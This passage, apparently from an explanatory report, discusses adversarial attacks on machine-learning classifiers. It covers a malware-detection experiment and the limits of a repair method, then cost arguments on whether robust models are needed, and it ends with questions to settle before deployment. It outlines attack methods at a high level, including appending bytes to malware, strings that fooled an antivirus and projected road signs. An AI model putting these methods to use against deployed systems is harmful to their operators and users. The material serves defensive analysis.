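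In the more severe malware experiment, a deliberately imperfect network classified 2,000 clean and 2,000 malicious files from their raw bytes and got 855 (21%) wrong. The researchers then added data to the ends of files until the network misclassified them with more than 97% confidence. This produced 1,036 adversarial files and raised the overall error rate to 37.5%. The whole ROC curve fell to around the level of random guessing, and the repair brought it back to what the researchers called a "gracefully degraded state".

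They appear to have estimated the score distributions from the same files they used to test the repair, so the result probably overstates how well the repair works. The repair can also create a new weakness. In the malware campaign, many reversals were at extreme scores, so an unaltered malicious file that the network confidently recognised could be accepted as clean. An attacker who noticed this could switch back to ordinary malware.

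The repair is difficult in practice mainly because it needs true labels from the campaign itself. Echauz and colleagues say that in computer security these can arrive in less than a second from an online service, or after several days for a device that is rarely connected. A device could instead check for an unusual number of scores near the threshold, but this check would have missed the malware campaign, in which no adversarial file had a score between −4 and 4. A two-sample test might detect such a campaign without labels, but it wouldn't show which answers to reverse.

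If attackers run a campaign with more inputs that are hard to classify, but each score still corresponds to the same probability as before, no correction can improve on the original answers. Echauz and colleagues think attackers would rarely have enough control over the inputs to achieve this exactly. To save time, they suggest simulating several campaigns in advance and storing a correction for each.

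### Whether most applications need a defence

In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. Their cost model compares an ordinary classifier of accuracy A with a robust one that is less accurate by z. It assumes that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, and that the robust one is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same and a share p of inputs are attacks, the two are equally good when

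z = A·p

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, robustness can save at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, so attacks would have to make up 8% of inputs to justify it. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the required share falls to about one in 1,150. Robust models still fail on many attacks, so the break-even shares are higher in practice. These figures also leave out the cost of training.

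Raff and colleagues also argue that attackers usually have easier options. Someone who could secretly alter a medical scan could probably change the patient's record instead. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition system and obtained $77 million with fake invoices. Raff and colleagues would have added stronger identity checks, such as fingerprints or in-person registration, instead of making the face recognition model robust.

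Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, and for products that attackers can reverse-engineer. Researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus software and found strings that made malware appear safe when added to it. Raff and colleagues considered robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in that case. They also expect the balance to change as companies close off easier routes of attack.

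Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, partly agree. They had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and concluded that small pixel changes were not a significant concern, because most attackers couldn't make them and those who could had no reason to keep them small. But the researchers found cruder attacks more likely and just as hard to stop. Earlier research had shown, for example, that projecting a false sign or lane marking onto a road could make a car stop or leave its lane.

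This supports using validators, though not necessarily the ones researchers usually test. A driving system should ignore a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, but its training data rarely distinguishes pictures of signs from real ones. Evtimov and colleagues found that methods for rejecting invalid inputs were less robust and more improvised than the models they protected, and that for many applications nobody had defined what a valid input was.

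They still preferred adding a separate guard over changing the model. Replacing a model is slow because other software often depends on the exact distribution of its outputs. Engineers can update a guard as soon as they learn of a new attack. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system. A system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs can therefore make an attack much harder, even if it would miss many attacks when judging each input alone.

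Raff and colleagues' argument is convincing where attackers gain little from success or have an easier way to get what they want. It is weaker where it relies on the small number of documented real-world attacks, because a successful attack may look like an ordinary error. The share of inputs that are attacks can also rise once attackers learn that a system is profitable to attack and poorly defended.

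### Questions to settle before deployment

- Who would attack, and with what access? If attackers have to query the service, a history of queries can help. If they can download the model or buy a device that contains it, they can prepare the attack elsewhere. The operator should also ask whether they could get the same result without fooling the model.
- How often will attacks happen? Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of predictions, which puts a limit on the likely share of attacks. If 3,000 sampled inputs contain none, the true share is probably below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, and the auditors must be able to recognise an attack, or at least the wrong answer it causes.
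- What happens to a rejected input? A second model might answer it, or the system might ask for another photograph or a different proof of identity. If rejection stops a machine or locks out a customer, an attacker may cause harm just by triggering the detector.
- Who reviews the alarms, and what can they tell from the input? A reviewer who sees a slightly altered cat will still see a cat. That is enough to correct the label, but it doesn't show whether the alarm came from an attack or an ordinary mistake. To decide whether to block an account or declare a campaign, the reviewer also needs the model's answer, the account's earlier queries and any true labels that arrive later.
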